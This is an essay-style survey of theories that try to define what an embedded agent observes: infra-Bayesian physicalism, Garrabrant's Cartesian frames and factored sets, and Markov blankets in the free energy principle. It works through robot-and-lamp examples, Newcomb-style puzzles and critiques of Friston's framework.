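The agent's observations depend on what it regards as its code. Suppose the robot's chip runs a camera driver that reads 250 from the buffer and divides it by 255, and a main program that receives the result, 0.98. If G is the main program, the robot observes 0.98. If G includes the driver, it observes 250. A bug in the driver counts as bad data under the first choice of G, and as the robot's own mistake in processing good data under the second. Both programs run on the same chip, and the bridge transform gives an exact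 answer for each, but it doesn't determine which of them is the agent. Kosoy and Appel also fix the sets of possible actions and observations at the start, as in the Cartesian framework, so the agent discovers which of its possible observations occur, not what the possibilities are.

An agent can obtain its code by quining, but quining returns only the code that its designer wrote as the agent. Although people do not have their source code, a commenter on Slepnev's proposal remarked that people can still find themselves in a model of the world if pointed to roughly the right place. Slepnev agreed that an AI should ideally manage with partial self-knowledge too, but said that nobody knew how to do this mathematically.

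Identifying an agent by its exact code also makes the agent fragile. If a magnet changes one instruction in the robot's processor, the robot then runs a slightly different program. Unlike AIXI, a physicalist agent can represent this, since its hypotheses may include universes that stop running G. But it has to treat the change as the end of G, even if the robot behaves almost exactly as before.

### Can a rock still run any program?

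The old objection to any search for programs is that a rock like Drescher's can be interpreted as running every program, given a table that pairs the rock's states with the program's steps. If such a table is enough for a rock to count as running a program, the robot's program runs in every rock, and its observations include anything someone writes in the table.

The bridge transform requires more than a table. We have to ask whether the hypothesis would imply a different state of the rock if G replied "wait" instead of "press". On any ordinary theory of rocks, it would not. The rock's state is therefore compatible with both replies, just as the lamp that was always off was compatible with both outputs, and the rock need not be running G. The usual form of the objection fails because the table describes what the rock did but doesn't make anything in the rock depend on the program.

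The definition still allows a hypothesis under which the rock's atoms do move according to G's replies. A simplicity prior has to make that hypothesis improbable, as it did with the apricot.

The lamp example also shows that the transform can't rule out that a program is running. A rock need not run G, but some unseen feature of the rock might depend on G. Kosoy and Appel can therefore conclude that certain programs definitely run, but not that any program doesn't.

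Facts that the agent already knows create a stranger difficulty. If the robot is certain that a program outputs 1, its hypothesis about the lamp that is always off contains only the pair (1, off). Changing the output to 0 gives (0, off), which the hypothesis excludes, so α cannot contain both outputs. The program then counts as running even though nothing in the universe reflects its output. A universe consisting of one rock would likewise count as running every program whose output the robot knows for certain.

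Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes the running of programs subjective, and suggest that it may not. If an agent has learned a fact, its physical state now records that fact, so the universe that contains the agent also reflects it, and another agent that knew this would agree. They present the argument tentatively and call for a more formal treatment. It works well for an agent's beliefs about its own universe, but it doesn't help with a hypothetical universe that contains only the rock, because nothing there has learned anything.

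### Why more computation is never worse

Kosoy and Appel avoid Slepnev's problem with paperclips by defining goals over computations instead of physical states. The loss depends on y and α, which have the same form under every hypothesis, so the agent doesn't need to translate its goal each time it considers new physics. For example, an agent that wants diamonds has a goal about a program that simulates the physics in which someone defined "diamond". A diamond exists if the universe runs the part of the simulation that contains it. By this definition, a detailed enough simulation of a lit lamp counts as a lit lamp, which most people who buy a robot to look after a lamp wouldn't expect.

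The one-sided answer about which programs run has a more troubling effect on goals. Suppose an agent has a loss of 8 if the universe runs its program in a red room and a loss of 5 if the universe never runs it, so it ought to prefer not running. Even when there is no physical trace of the program, the bridge transform includes the possibility that it is running unnoticed in a red room. The agent judges plans by their worst case, so its loss is 8 either way and its preference has no effect.

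In general, the agent behaves as if its loss could never go up when the universe runs more computations. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle and build it into the loss function. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. Running in neither room must be at least as bad as running in one, and running in one must be at least as bad as running in both.

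The principle has odd consequences for an agent that cares only about its own experiences. Its death is the worst possible outcome, and creating another copy of it can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel define such an agent's total loss as the lowest loss among its copies. If one copy is in the red room with a loss of 8 and another is in the green room with a loss of 2, the total is 2. Similarly, for agents with wider concerns, the worst outcome is always the destruction of everything they care about, even though people can easily imagine worlds they consider worse than nothing.

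Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists. Another suggestion was that an agent can never be certain that death is the end. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death will rank above the worst possible life. They also considered that the theory might be flawed, or that the principle should be accepted with all its consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

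### A conservative transform

Ogren's revision replaces the bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics. The new transform starts with the contributions in Br(Θ) and keeps only the maximal ones, in which no weight could move to a triple with a larger α. This rules out extra computations for which physics provides no evidence. It then applies the replacement functions s again and adds the averages, limits and lower weights that the definition of a hypothesis requires.

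For the lamp that is always off, the original transform allowed α to be {1} or {0, 1} when the output was 1. The conservative transform allows only {0, 1}, so the agent can conclude that the program is not running. The agent that preferred not running to the red room can now act on that preference, because it no longer has to allow for a red room that left no trace. An agent with several copies also no longer has to care only about the luckiest one. For example, it could average their losses, which would give 5 for the copies in the red and green rooms.

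The conservative transform lacks a property of the original that Kosoy and Appel valued, which is that making a hypothesis more informative never adds new possibilities to the result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a small counterexample with one physical state and two computational universes. If the agent knows nothing about which computational universe is correct, the conservative transform implies that physics has no connection with computation. If the agent then learns that the first one is correct, the transform implies that physics reflects this fact. The agent has gone from being certain of one thing to being certain of the opposite, without finding any error in its earlier belief.

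The example is less damaging than it looks, because a universe with only one possible state cannot contain an agent whose memory changes when it learns. In a richer universe, learning would be a physical event. But Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal contributions in 2021 and rejected the idea because it would lose this property, which they expected to interfere with learning in some way. Checking that expectation requires a theory of how physicalist agents learn, and in April 2025 Ogren described the lack of one as the biggest remaining gap in the theory.

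## Cartesian frames and factored sets: observation defined by what choices can depend on

Infra-Bayesian physicalism still starts with a fixed list of inputs that the agent's program might receive. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, has proposed a theory that doesn't need this starting point. In his theory, an agent has a set of options, and a fact is observable if the agent's choice can depend on it. Someone who can choose to carry an umbrella only if it rains can therefore observe rain, whether they look out of the window or listen to the forecast.

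A Cartesian frame, the basic object in *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair. Option a in environment e results in the world a · e. We can write a small frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment, like a game's payoff table with worlds in place of payoffs. The frame has no input channel, and its agent need not be an object that lasts through time. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) treats inputs, outputs and time as things to derive from the table.

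### Rain and an umbrella

Garrabrant's main example has two environments, rain and dry, and an agent with four options.

| Option | If it rains | If it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Carry only if it is dry | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |

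A fact corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. The agent can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that meets these conditions in every environment e:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

In other words, a acts like a₀ when the fact holds and like a₁ when it doesn't. Let S be the worlds with rain. If a₀ is "always" and a₁ is "never", a must be "only if it rains". If a₀ is "never" and a₁ is "always", a must be "only if it is dry". If a₀ is "only if it rains" and a₁ is "only if it is dry", a must be "always". All sixteen ordered pairs have such an option because the table contains every combination of a rainy outcome with a dry one, so rain is observable.

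If we delete the two conditional options, no remaining option matches "always" in rain and "never" when it is dry. Rain is then unobservable, and the only observable facts are the one that holds in every world and the one that holds in none.

Garrabrant points out that we can treat either pair of options as basic. We can start from "always" and "never" and build the other two as policies, or start from "match the rain" and "match the dry weather" and build "always" and "never" from those. An agent that can only choose between "match the rain" and "match the dry weather" can't observe rain either, even though what it does depends on the weather in both cases. For example, if a machine raises an umbrella when a sensor gets wet, and a switch reverses this behaviour, someone can set the switch without knowing the weather.

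Oddly, an agent whose only option is "always" can observe everything, because the only pair to test is that option with itself. Adding "never" makes rain unobservable, and adding "only if it rains" doesn't make it observable again, because "only if it is dry" is still missing. So a robot that can do anything in the table except carry an umbrella only on dry days cannot observe rain under this definition, although most people would say that it can detect rain, since it can carry the umbrella exactly when it rains.

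*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defends the result for the agent with one option. It argues that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on, and an agent with only one option can trivially condition its choice on anything. This is consistent, but it shows that an event can be "observable" in this theory even if nothing has reached the agent.

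### Nothing is both controlled and observed

An agent controls a fact if one of its options makes the fact true in every environment and another makes it false in every environment. Garrabrant proves that if there is at least one environment, no fact is both controllable and observable. For example, suppose the agent tries to act like "never" if it carries an umbrella and like "always" if it doesn't. It would then have to leave the umbrella behind whenever it carried it. No option can do this, so the agent can't observe whether it carries an umbrella.

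The argument needs only one environment in which the agent's choice affects the fact. A robot might be able to write numbers into its own buffer, as Ring and Orseau's agents could with their delusion box. In a dark room, the buffer holds a low number under one option and a high number under another, so its contents aren't observable in a frame that includes both options. The lamp can still be observable, provided the robot can make its choices depend on it.

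The exclusion seems too strict for a robot that watches its own arm to correct its aim. A frame has no built-in time. If each option is a plan for a whole year, the observable facts are only those that the agent can take into account at the start of the year. Garrabrant adds structure to represent what the agent learns later, though he came to think that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time.

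He also considers a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The meteor strike counts as observable because the outcome is the same under every option, even though the agent does not exist in that world to observe it.

### Which link of the lamp chain?

Suppose the robot has four options: always press the switch, never press it, press on a high reading, and press on a low reading. At first, the frame contains only two environments, one where the lamp is on and the buffer reads high, and one where the lamp is off and the buffer reads low. Under the definition, the robot can observe both that the lamp is on and that the buffer reads high, because the two facts hold in exactly the same worlds. It can also observe that the lamp next door has power, if the frame has no environment in which that lamp behaves differently from the robot's.

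If we add an environment in which the lamp is off but a stuck pixel makes the buffer read high, the lamp is no longer observable. To observe it, the robot would need an option that presses when the lamp is lit and waits when the pixel is stuck, and it has no such option because the reading is the same in both cases. The high reading is still observable. If we then add an environment in which a stray particle changes the number between the buffer and the cache, the buffer's contents stop being observable too, and only the number in the cache remains observable.

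Each possible fault the modeller includes therefore moves the observable facts closer to the decision. Conversely, Garrabrant shows that removing environments never makes an observable fact unobservable. People can observe Davidson's rabbits if the frame includes no visual illusions, but little beyond the states of their own nerves if it includes every kind of deception. The definition gives an exact answer in each case, but only after someone has decided which errors are possible.

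The definition also does not distinguish immediate sense data from what follows from them. If an agent can observe two facts, it can observe whether both hold, whether either holds, and whether each is false.

### An agent that gets hot when it thinks

The result also depends on how finely we describe the worlds. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, another essay in Garrabrant's 2020 series, describes an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The AI has six options. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then give either the right answer or the wrong one. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without working out the answer, and either stay cool or waste energy and get hot.

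The AI can observe whether the number is prime when the description ignores temperature, but not when the description includes it. With temperature included, the AI would need an option that combines the two that stay cool, answering "prime" for primes and "not prime" for other numbers without heating up. It has no such option, because it has to compute to get the right answer, and computing makes it hot.

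Garrabrant accepts that observability is relative to a level of description. For an agent to observe an event, the description must leave out the internal difference between following a policy conditional on that event and following a constant policy. A complete physical description includes this difference. If the description of each world records which option the agent took, a conditional option never produces exactly the same world as a constant one, so an agent with two or more options can observe only what is bound to be true or bound to be false. A physicist with a perfect model of the robot, down to the state of each transistor, would have to ignore some of that detail before the robot could count as observing anything else.

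### Observing what does not happen

Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) offered a new definition of observation within a different mathematical theory. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds with a list of factors. Each factor divides the worlds into classes, such as rainy and dry, and choosing one class from every factor must leave exactly one world.

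We can describe the umbrella example with three factors: the weather, what the agent would do in rain, and what the agent would do in dry weather. Each factor has two classes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The weather's history contains only the weather, while the history of whether the agent carries an umbrella contains all three factors. Two variables are orthogonal, written ⊥, if their histories share no factors. They are orthogonal given an event if their histories share no factors when we consider only the worlds in which the event occurs.

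Let A be the agent's choice, let E be an event, and let W describe everything about the world that the agent cares about. Definition 46 states that A observes E with respect to W if

1. A ⊥ X_E, where X_E is the variable "E or not E", and
2. A ⊥ W | not E.

The first condition means that the choice can't affect whether E happens. The second means that if E doesn't happen, the choice can't affect anything the agent cares about.

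Suppose E is rain and A is the decision about what to do in rain. The weather and this decision are separate factors, so the first condition holds. If it is dry, what happens depends on the other decision, so the second condition also holds. A therefore observes rain in all eight worlds, including the four dry ones.

Garrabrant means that the agent can safely assume E when it makes this choice, so an agent can observe E in this sense even if E doesn't happen. The assumption is true if it is raining, and it does no harm if it is dry, because the choice then makes no difference. Similarly, a person writing instructions for a fire can assume that there is a fire, even if one never breaks out.

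The agent as a whole doesn't observe the event of rain in this sense, because its decision for dry weather matters when it is dry. Garrabrant therefore adds a definition for variables. An agent observes the weather if its choice doesn't affect the weather and the agent can be divided into parts, one for each kind of weather, so that each part's decision has no effect in other weather. An agent that makes a single decision for all weather can't be divided this way, so it doesn't observe the weather.

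Here too, W has to leave something out on dry days, namely what the agent would have done in rain. Otherwise the decision about rain would affect W on those days, and the second condition would fail.

### Two tests with a predictor

Garrabrant applies the definition to two puzzles from decision theory. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which he takes from Drescher, an agent faces two open boxes. The small one contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large one if it foresaw that the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full. Otherwise the large box is empty. The agent looks at the boxes and chooses between taking the large one and taking both.

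The agent can see that the large box is full in the usual sense, but it doesn't observe the contents under this definition. The first condition fails because whether the box is full depends on what the agent would do on seeing it full. The agent can't safely treat the million as given and take both boxes, because an agent that reasons this way finds the large box empty. The second condition holds if the predictor is perfect, because the box is then empty only when the agent would have taken both, so the decision doesn't vary among the worlds where the box is empty.

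In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it foresaw that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

The agent's decision can't affect the coin, so this time the first condition holds. The second fails, because what the agent would do on tails determines how much it gets on heads. The agent therefore doesn't observe that the coin landed tails, even with the coin lying in front of it. If it treats tails as given, paying simply costs $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

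½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

These conclusions help decide when an agent may treat what it sees as a settled fact in its reasoning, but they describe seeing poorly. Light from the coin reaches the agent's eye in the same way whether or not a predictor is involved, and the agent can report the result correctly. Quine and Shapere would both have said that the agent observed the coin.

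The conditions also either hold completely or fail. If the predictor is right only 60 per cent of the time, the box's contents still depend partly on the agent's choice, so the first condition fails. Much the same could be true of the umbrella if a friend who knows the agent's habits decides whether to bring a spare. Garrabrant suggests that an agent might treat orthogonality as a simplifying assumption that is only approximately true. That would let people observe ordinary coins and weather, but he doesn't specify how large an error the agent may ignore.

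### Where the frame comes from

A frame or a factored set determines what is observable, so the difficulty is in choosing one. The paper *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes each frame as a way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. Its example is a company, which we can treat as one agent, as several departments or as many employees. A company may be able to set its prices according to a fact that only its finance department knows. That fact is then observable for the company but not for the sales department, and both frames are legitimate.

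As in the standard loop, the mathematics doesn't determine which part is the agent, since swapping a frame's rows and columns makes the weather the agent. The Alignment Newsletter presents the theory as an alternative formalism for cases where no sharp line divides agent from environment. The theory provides no method for finding an agent inside a neural network.

Garrabrant hopes that approximate versions of "input" and "output" will depend less on exactly where we draw the boundary. The robot example offers some support for this, since we can say that the robot observes the lamp without deciding whether the camera is part of the robot. But this works only while the camera is reliable, and the question matters because cameras can fail.

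Factored sets seem more promising for finding the structure in data. Garrabrant developed them to address a weakness in Judea Pearl's standard theory of causal inference, which requires someone to supply the variables in advance. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for instance, may reason correctly from the wrong variables. Garrabrant wants the reasoner to be able to compare different ways of dividing the world into variables.

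Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and a person who pays no attention to the weather carries an umbrella on 80 per cent of them. Weather and umbrella are independent, so they can serve as factors. Someone might instead use umbrella and "match", which is true when the person carries the umbrella in rain or leaves it at home in dry weather. These two variables also pick out each of the four worlds. If they were the factors, the person's choice would help determine whether it rained. But match is true on 30 per cent of the days when the person carries the umbrella and 70 per cent of the days when they don't, so the two variables aren't independent, which is evidence against using them as factors.

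If rain and the umbrella each had probability one half, "match" would be independent of both, and we could not use the data to distinguish the three possible pairs. Garrabrant lists this uniform distribution over four worlds as a major obstacle to one of his planned applications. The number of possible factorisations also grows quickly, from 4 for a set of four worlds to 1,681 for a set of eight. It isn't known whether a computer could always work out which facts about time follow from a given list of independences.

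Even a unique factorisation would not determine which factor is the agent or what belongs in W. Garrabrant's method of inference also assumes some observation, because it begins with probabilities over a set of "observably distinct worlds", so the reasoner must already be able to tell some worlds apart. The method can help a scientist find variables using data they already have, but it can't be used to identify which events count as that data.

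### Options without a mechanism

Both theories also take the agent's freedom to choose as basic, but a robot's program does only one thing in each situation. If we list only what the program actually does, the robot has one option and counts as observing everything. To get a more sensible answer, we have to include things the robot could have done, and we need a reason to include "press only when the buffer reads low" but not "press only when the lamp is really lit". The obvious reason is that the program reads the buffer. We have to know this fact about how the machine works before we can write down the table.

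An agent can also have an option without using it. Suppose a man could look out of the window but decides to carry his umbrella every day and never looks. Rain is observable for him because conditional options, such as carrying the umbrella only if it rains, were available. But no light from the rain has reached his eyes, and nothing has happened that we could call his observation. The theories describe which facts his choice could have depended on, while the question about the lamp was which event carried the information.

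Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, extends the frames to many agents by giving the table an extra dimension for each one, and uses them to model the characters that a language model simulates. Marks keeps the formal condition for observability, which involves neither beliefs nor evidence, but explains it as an agent's ability to update on whether a fact holds, which is a natural reading of the word. An agent that learns about the rain but has no options that depend on it fails the condition, while an agent with one option and no beliefs passes.

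## Markov blankets: sensory states defined by conditional independence

Once we know the signal in the cable from the robot's camera, knowing about the lamp doesn't help us predict the processor's state. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use this kind of statistical separation to divide the physical world into things and their surroundings. If they are right, the physical system's behavior determines an agent's sensory states, so nobody has to supply the agent's program or the list of options that Garrabrant's theories require.

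### Inside, outside and in between

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as an aid to reasoning about many uncertain variables at once. Let μ stand for the internal states of a thing, η for the external states and b for the states in between. Then b is a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

In other words, once we know b, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones.

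*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with a burglar alarm. Power surges set it off, and so does movement in the house, whether by a burglar or a neighbour's cat. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The alarm and the tinnitus form the Markov blanket of John's call, because once we know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is, nothing else helps us predict whether he will phone.

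In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, once we know the alarm has gone off, a surge would explain it and make movement less likely.

Friston applies the idea to physical things. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the blanket into sensory states, which external states influence directly, and active states, which make up the rest. Influence then runs in a circle from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external ones. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes a single cell's membrane as sensory, the protein filaments beneath it as active, and the rest of the cell's contents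 as internal. In the robot, the camera would be sensory and the motors active.

The wider theory, the free energy principle, originally concerned systems in a steady state, where the probabilities of the system's states no longer change. Each blanket state has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, so we can pair the two. Suppose that when the robot's buffer reads high, the lamp is on 90 per cent of the time and some quantity in the program averages 7. When the buffer reads low, the lamp is on 10 per cent of the time and the quantity averages 2. We can then read 7 as a belief that the lamp is probably on and 2 as a belief that it is probably off. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) describes this as "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". If this description is right, the agent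 uses its sensory states to revise its beliefs.

Friston's best-known demonstration, from 2013, is a simulated "primordial soup" of particles in a fluid. A third of the particles could not exert electrochemical forces on the others. Friston let the soup settle, recorded which particles affected which, and classed the eight most densely connected particles as internal. He then used the rule about causes and effects to find their blanket. The sensory and active particles formed a layer around the eight, rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he could have picked more or fewer than eight, that he ignored the Newtonian forces in the simulation, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a very different network.

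### Three blankets in one chain

Suppose a chain has five links: the lamp, the light at the lens, the charge on the chip, the voltage in the cable and the state of the processor. Each is either high or low, the lamp is high half the time, and each later link copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.9. Two copying steps give the right result if both succeed or both fail, so the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For three steps it is 0.756, and for all four about 0.70. So without any other information, knowing the lamp's state helps us predict the processor's.

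Now suppose we learn that one of the middle links is high.

| Link known to be high | Lamp on | Processor high | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the lens | 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.6804 |
| Charge on the chip | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.6724 |
| Voltage in the cable | 0.756 | 0.9 | 0.6804 |

In every row, the last number is the product of the two before it, as the formula requires. The same is true if the link is low. Each middle link perfectly separates the lamp from the processor, so conditional independence alone isn't enough to pick one of them.

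A stricter rule would require the blanket to separate the processor from everything else, including the other links. The cable is then the only middle link that qualifies. But if we count the cable as internal too, the blanket moves to the chip, and if we also count the chip as internal, it moves to the lens. Where the blanket falls therefore depends on what we have already counted as internal.

Even if only the processor counts as inside, the answer depends on how finely we describe the chain. If we treat the two halves of the cable as separate variables, the blanket shrinks to the nearer half. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who applied the same regress to the brain. He argued that if we have access only to the nearest cause, we have access only to the chemicals at the last synapse or the ions at the last gate.

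Another problem is that the formula does not require a blanket to carry the signal, so a perfect copy of a variable can serve as one. Suppose a patch of light appears on the far wall exactly when the lamp is on. If we know whether the patch is there, we know whether the lamp is on, so the patch separates the lamp from the processor even if no light from the patch ever reaches the camera.

### Part of the map or part of the territory?

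The rule about causes and effects can also put the wrong things in the blanket. In an example from Bruineberg and colleagues, a doctor's hammer and a patient's motor command can each make neurons in the spine fire, which moves the leg. If the motor command is an internal state, the firing is its direct effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket and is a sensory state under Friston's partition. By the same reasoning, a gust of wind that pushes the robot's arm would be one of the robot's sensory states even if the robot could not detect wind.

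Friston and his co-authors had already noted in their 2020 paper that the rule about causes and effects does not directly apply to systems whose parts keep influencing one another over time. They instead define the blanket by the probabilities of the steady state. The hammer example is therefore a stronger objection to the 2013 procedure than to the later definition.

Bruineberg and colleagues also argue, more generally, that researchers have moved from "Pearl blankets" to "Friston blankets" without justifying the step. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model, as a contour line is a feature of a map. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, like a river that the map shows. The blanket depends on which network is used as the model, and the best network for a knee or a brain depends on the available data, the purpose of the model and the computing power available. Yet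 in 2019 Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and others claimed that "we are letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries".

One response is to count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this excludes too few systems. Researchers have described a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, as minimising free energy, and have modelled the Earth's climate as the planet's Markov blanket.

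In their commentary on the article, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) object that the sharp distinction overlooks a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more sceptical than the article and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle debates about whether the mind is confined to the head.

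Ramstead has since taken a more modest position. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else". They say that labelling something an object is useful for prediction and compression but gives it no special metaphysical status. This concedes much of the criticism. If every good model of the robot had a blanket at the camera, that would still be a fact about the robot, but good models of the lamp chain put the blanket in different places.

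### What the program remembers

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston and his colleagues had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires that internal and external states do not directly affect each other. The other requires that, in the steady state, they are statistically independent given the blanket states at the same moment. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

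One of their counterexamples has four variables, one each for external, sensory, active and internal states. The external and internal variables do not directly influence each other, so the system meets the first definition. But when the sensory and active variables are held fixed, a correlation of about 0.15 remains between the external and internal ones (36/236, from the published matrix), so the system fails the second.

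Memory produces the same effect in the robot. Suppose its sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, the lamp hasn't changed since the last reading, and the program has stored that reading. Given only a high current reading, the lamp is on with probability 0.9. If the stored reading was also high, the probability rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and if it was low, the probability falls to 0.5. The program's internal state therefore contains information about the lamp that the current reading doesn't. This can't happen under the second definition. An agent that fits it can have a memory, but Biehl and colleagues note that its internal states are no better at predicting external states than the blanket is.

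Friston and colleagues reply that the free energy principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions, and admit that early versions did not make this explicit. This protects the mathematics but makes the theory less general. Da Costa (2023) explains in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* that researchers later concluded that the proper blanket is over paths, meaning whole histories, instead of states at one moment. This handles the robot's memory, because someone who knows every reading the robot has received learns nothing more about the lamp from the program's stored copy. Da Costa also reports a conjecture, so far with only partial proofs, that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in sufficiently complex systems. If it held for animals, it would be hard to explain how a squirrel's memory can carry information about a nut that it can't currently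 sense.

Biehl and colleagues also question the labels "sensory" and "active". Under an extra assumption in some versions of the theory, the four kinds of state form a chain in which sensory states affect internal states only through active ones. Friston and colleagues accept this as a special case, though in their general case sensory states affect internal states directly. They find the special case natural for a simple cell, whose membrane (sensory) touches its filaments (active), which touch the interior. But in such a cell only the filaments affect the interior directly, so it isn't obvious why the membrane's states, rather than the filaments', should count as the cell's observations.

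The most serious technical objection is to the claim that internal states encode beliefs. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that a system can meet both definitions without its internal states encoding beliefs in the way the original theory requires. Even where a suitable belief exists, it can differ from the correct probabilities by any amount. Friston and colleagues find the second result unremarkable and relate it to the difference between exact and approximate inference. But an approximation with no limit on its error is a weak basis for saying that a system has inferred anything.

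Later versions attach the belief to the average or most likely internal state for each blanket state, like the 7 and the 2 in the robot's program. Biehl and colleagues say that their counterexamples don't apply to this version, but they point out that such a belief depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear in what sense the internal states hold it. For example, a particular robot's program might be at 4 when the average is 7.

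Miguel Aguilera and three co-authors make a related point in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022). According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Aguilera's team argues that the theory describes behaviour by averaging over many possible trajectories, and that under the team's assumptions these averages reveal nothing about what an individual agent does. Beck and Ramstead accept that the steady-state theory covers only a rather special class of objects, those that interact sparsely or weakly with their surroundings. They think the theory of paths resolves several such objections because it needs no assumptions about a steady state.

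However, the theory of paths does not determine which events count as observations in the lamp example. The complete history of the light at the lens separates the lamp from the processor, but so does the complete history of the chip or of the cable.

### Finding boundaries in data

Beck and Ramstead agree that there are far too many Markov blankets in a system. The number grows combinatorially with the number of parts, and any stretch of a fuse has a blanket whether or not it is burning. Earlier work reduced the number by requiring a thing to keep the same parts, but that excludes flames and living bodies, which exchange matter with their surroundings. Beck and Ramstead instead let boundaries move and prefer the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

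Their algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. It labels every element at every moment as environment, boundary or object. It also assumes three sets of large-scale variables, one for each label. The environment's and object's variables can affect each other only through the boundary's, and each element depends only on the variables for its current label. An element's label may change, but not directly from object to environment.

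Neither the labels nor the large-scale variables are known at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. In each of many cycles, it uses its current estimate of the variables to assign the labels, uses the labels to improve that estimate, and then adjusts the rules that connect them. Because the result can depend on the starting point, Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity.

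Beck and Ramstead tested the new algorithm on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball striking one end knocks a ball away from the other. An earlier method with fixed boundaries always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only during collisions. In the next most common result, the still balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead say people also see the cradle in these two ways. The object's inputs differ between the two results, because in the first it has a boundary only during collisions, while in the second a row of still balls always separates it from the environment.

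The burning-fuse experiment used 200 simulated flames, with temperature, fuel and oxidiser measured at 200 points. The best run labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and the object vanished when the flame went out. Some other runs, which scored worse, labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object. The flame's internal variable mostly tracked the release of heat. Oddly, the environment's variable tracked the flame's position better than the internal variable did.

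The third system, the Lorenz attractor, is a single point that moves chaotically around two centres. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between, so the labels distinguish phases of a motion rather than an inside from an outside. The last test was a simulated cell that forms from a disordered mass of particles. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: the initial disorder, an early and a later form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus. Eight particles between the membrane and the nucleus kept changing labels.

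Beck and Ramstead say that their approach removes the need for users to draw arbitrary boundaries, such as those that designers of learning systems draw for convenience. Nobody marked the edge of the flame by hand, but the user still chooses what to measure, how many objects to allow (one for the fuse and eleven for the cell), how many large-scale variables each label has and what form the laws take. They assumed linear laws, and they warn that the resulting algorithm can't be relied on for prediction. They judged the labels mainly by whether the labels matched human intuition.

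The algorithm also treats object and environment symmetrically, so with a single object someone has to decide which side is the agent. It doesn't divide the boundary into sensory and active parts either, and we would need that division before we could call any part of the boundary an observation.

None of the four tests involved a robot with a camera. If the lens, chip and cable carried nearly the same signal, a single variable could describe all three, and the simplest labelling might well put all three in the boundary. The robot's observation would then be the signal they share, not an event at any one of them.

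## Reinforcement learning: a boundary drawn by the designer

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward for good results. The designer has to decide what the program observes before it can learn anything. Designers draw this boundary for convenience, which Beck and Ramstead wanted to avoid by finding boundaries in data.

### The limit of control

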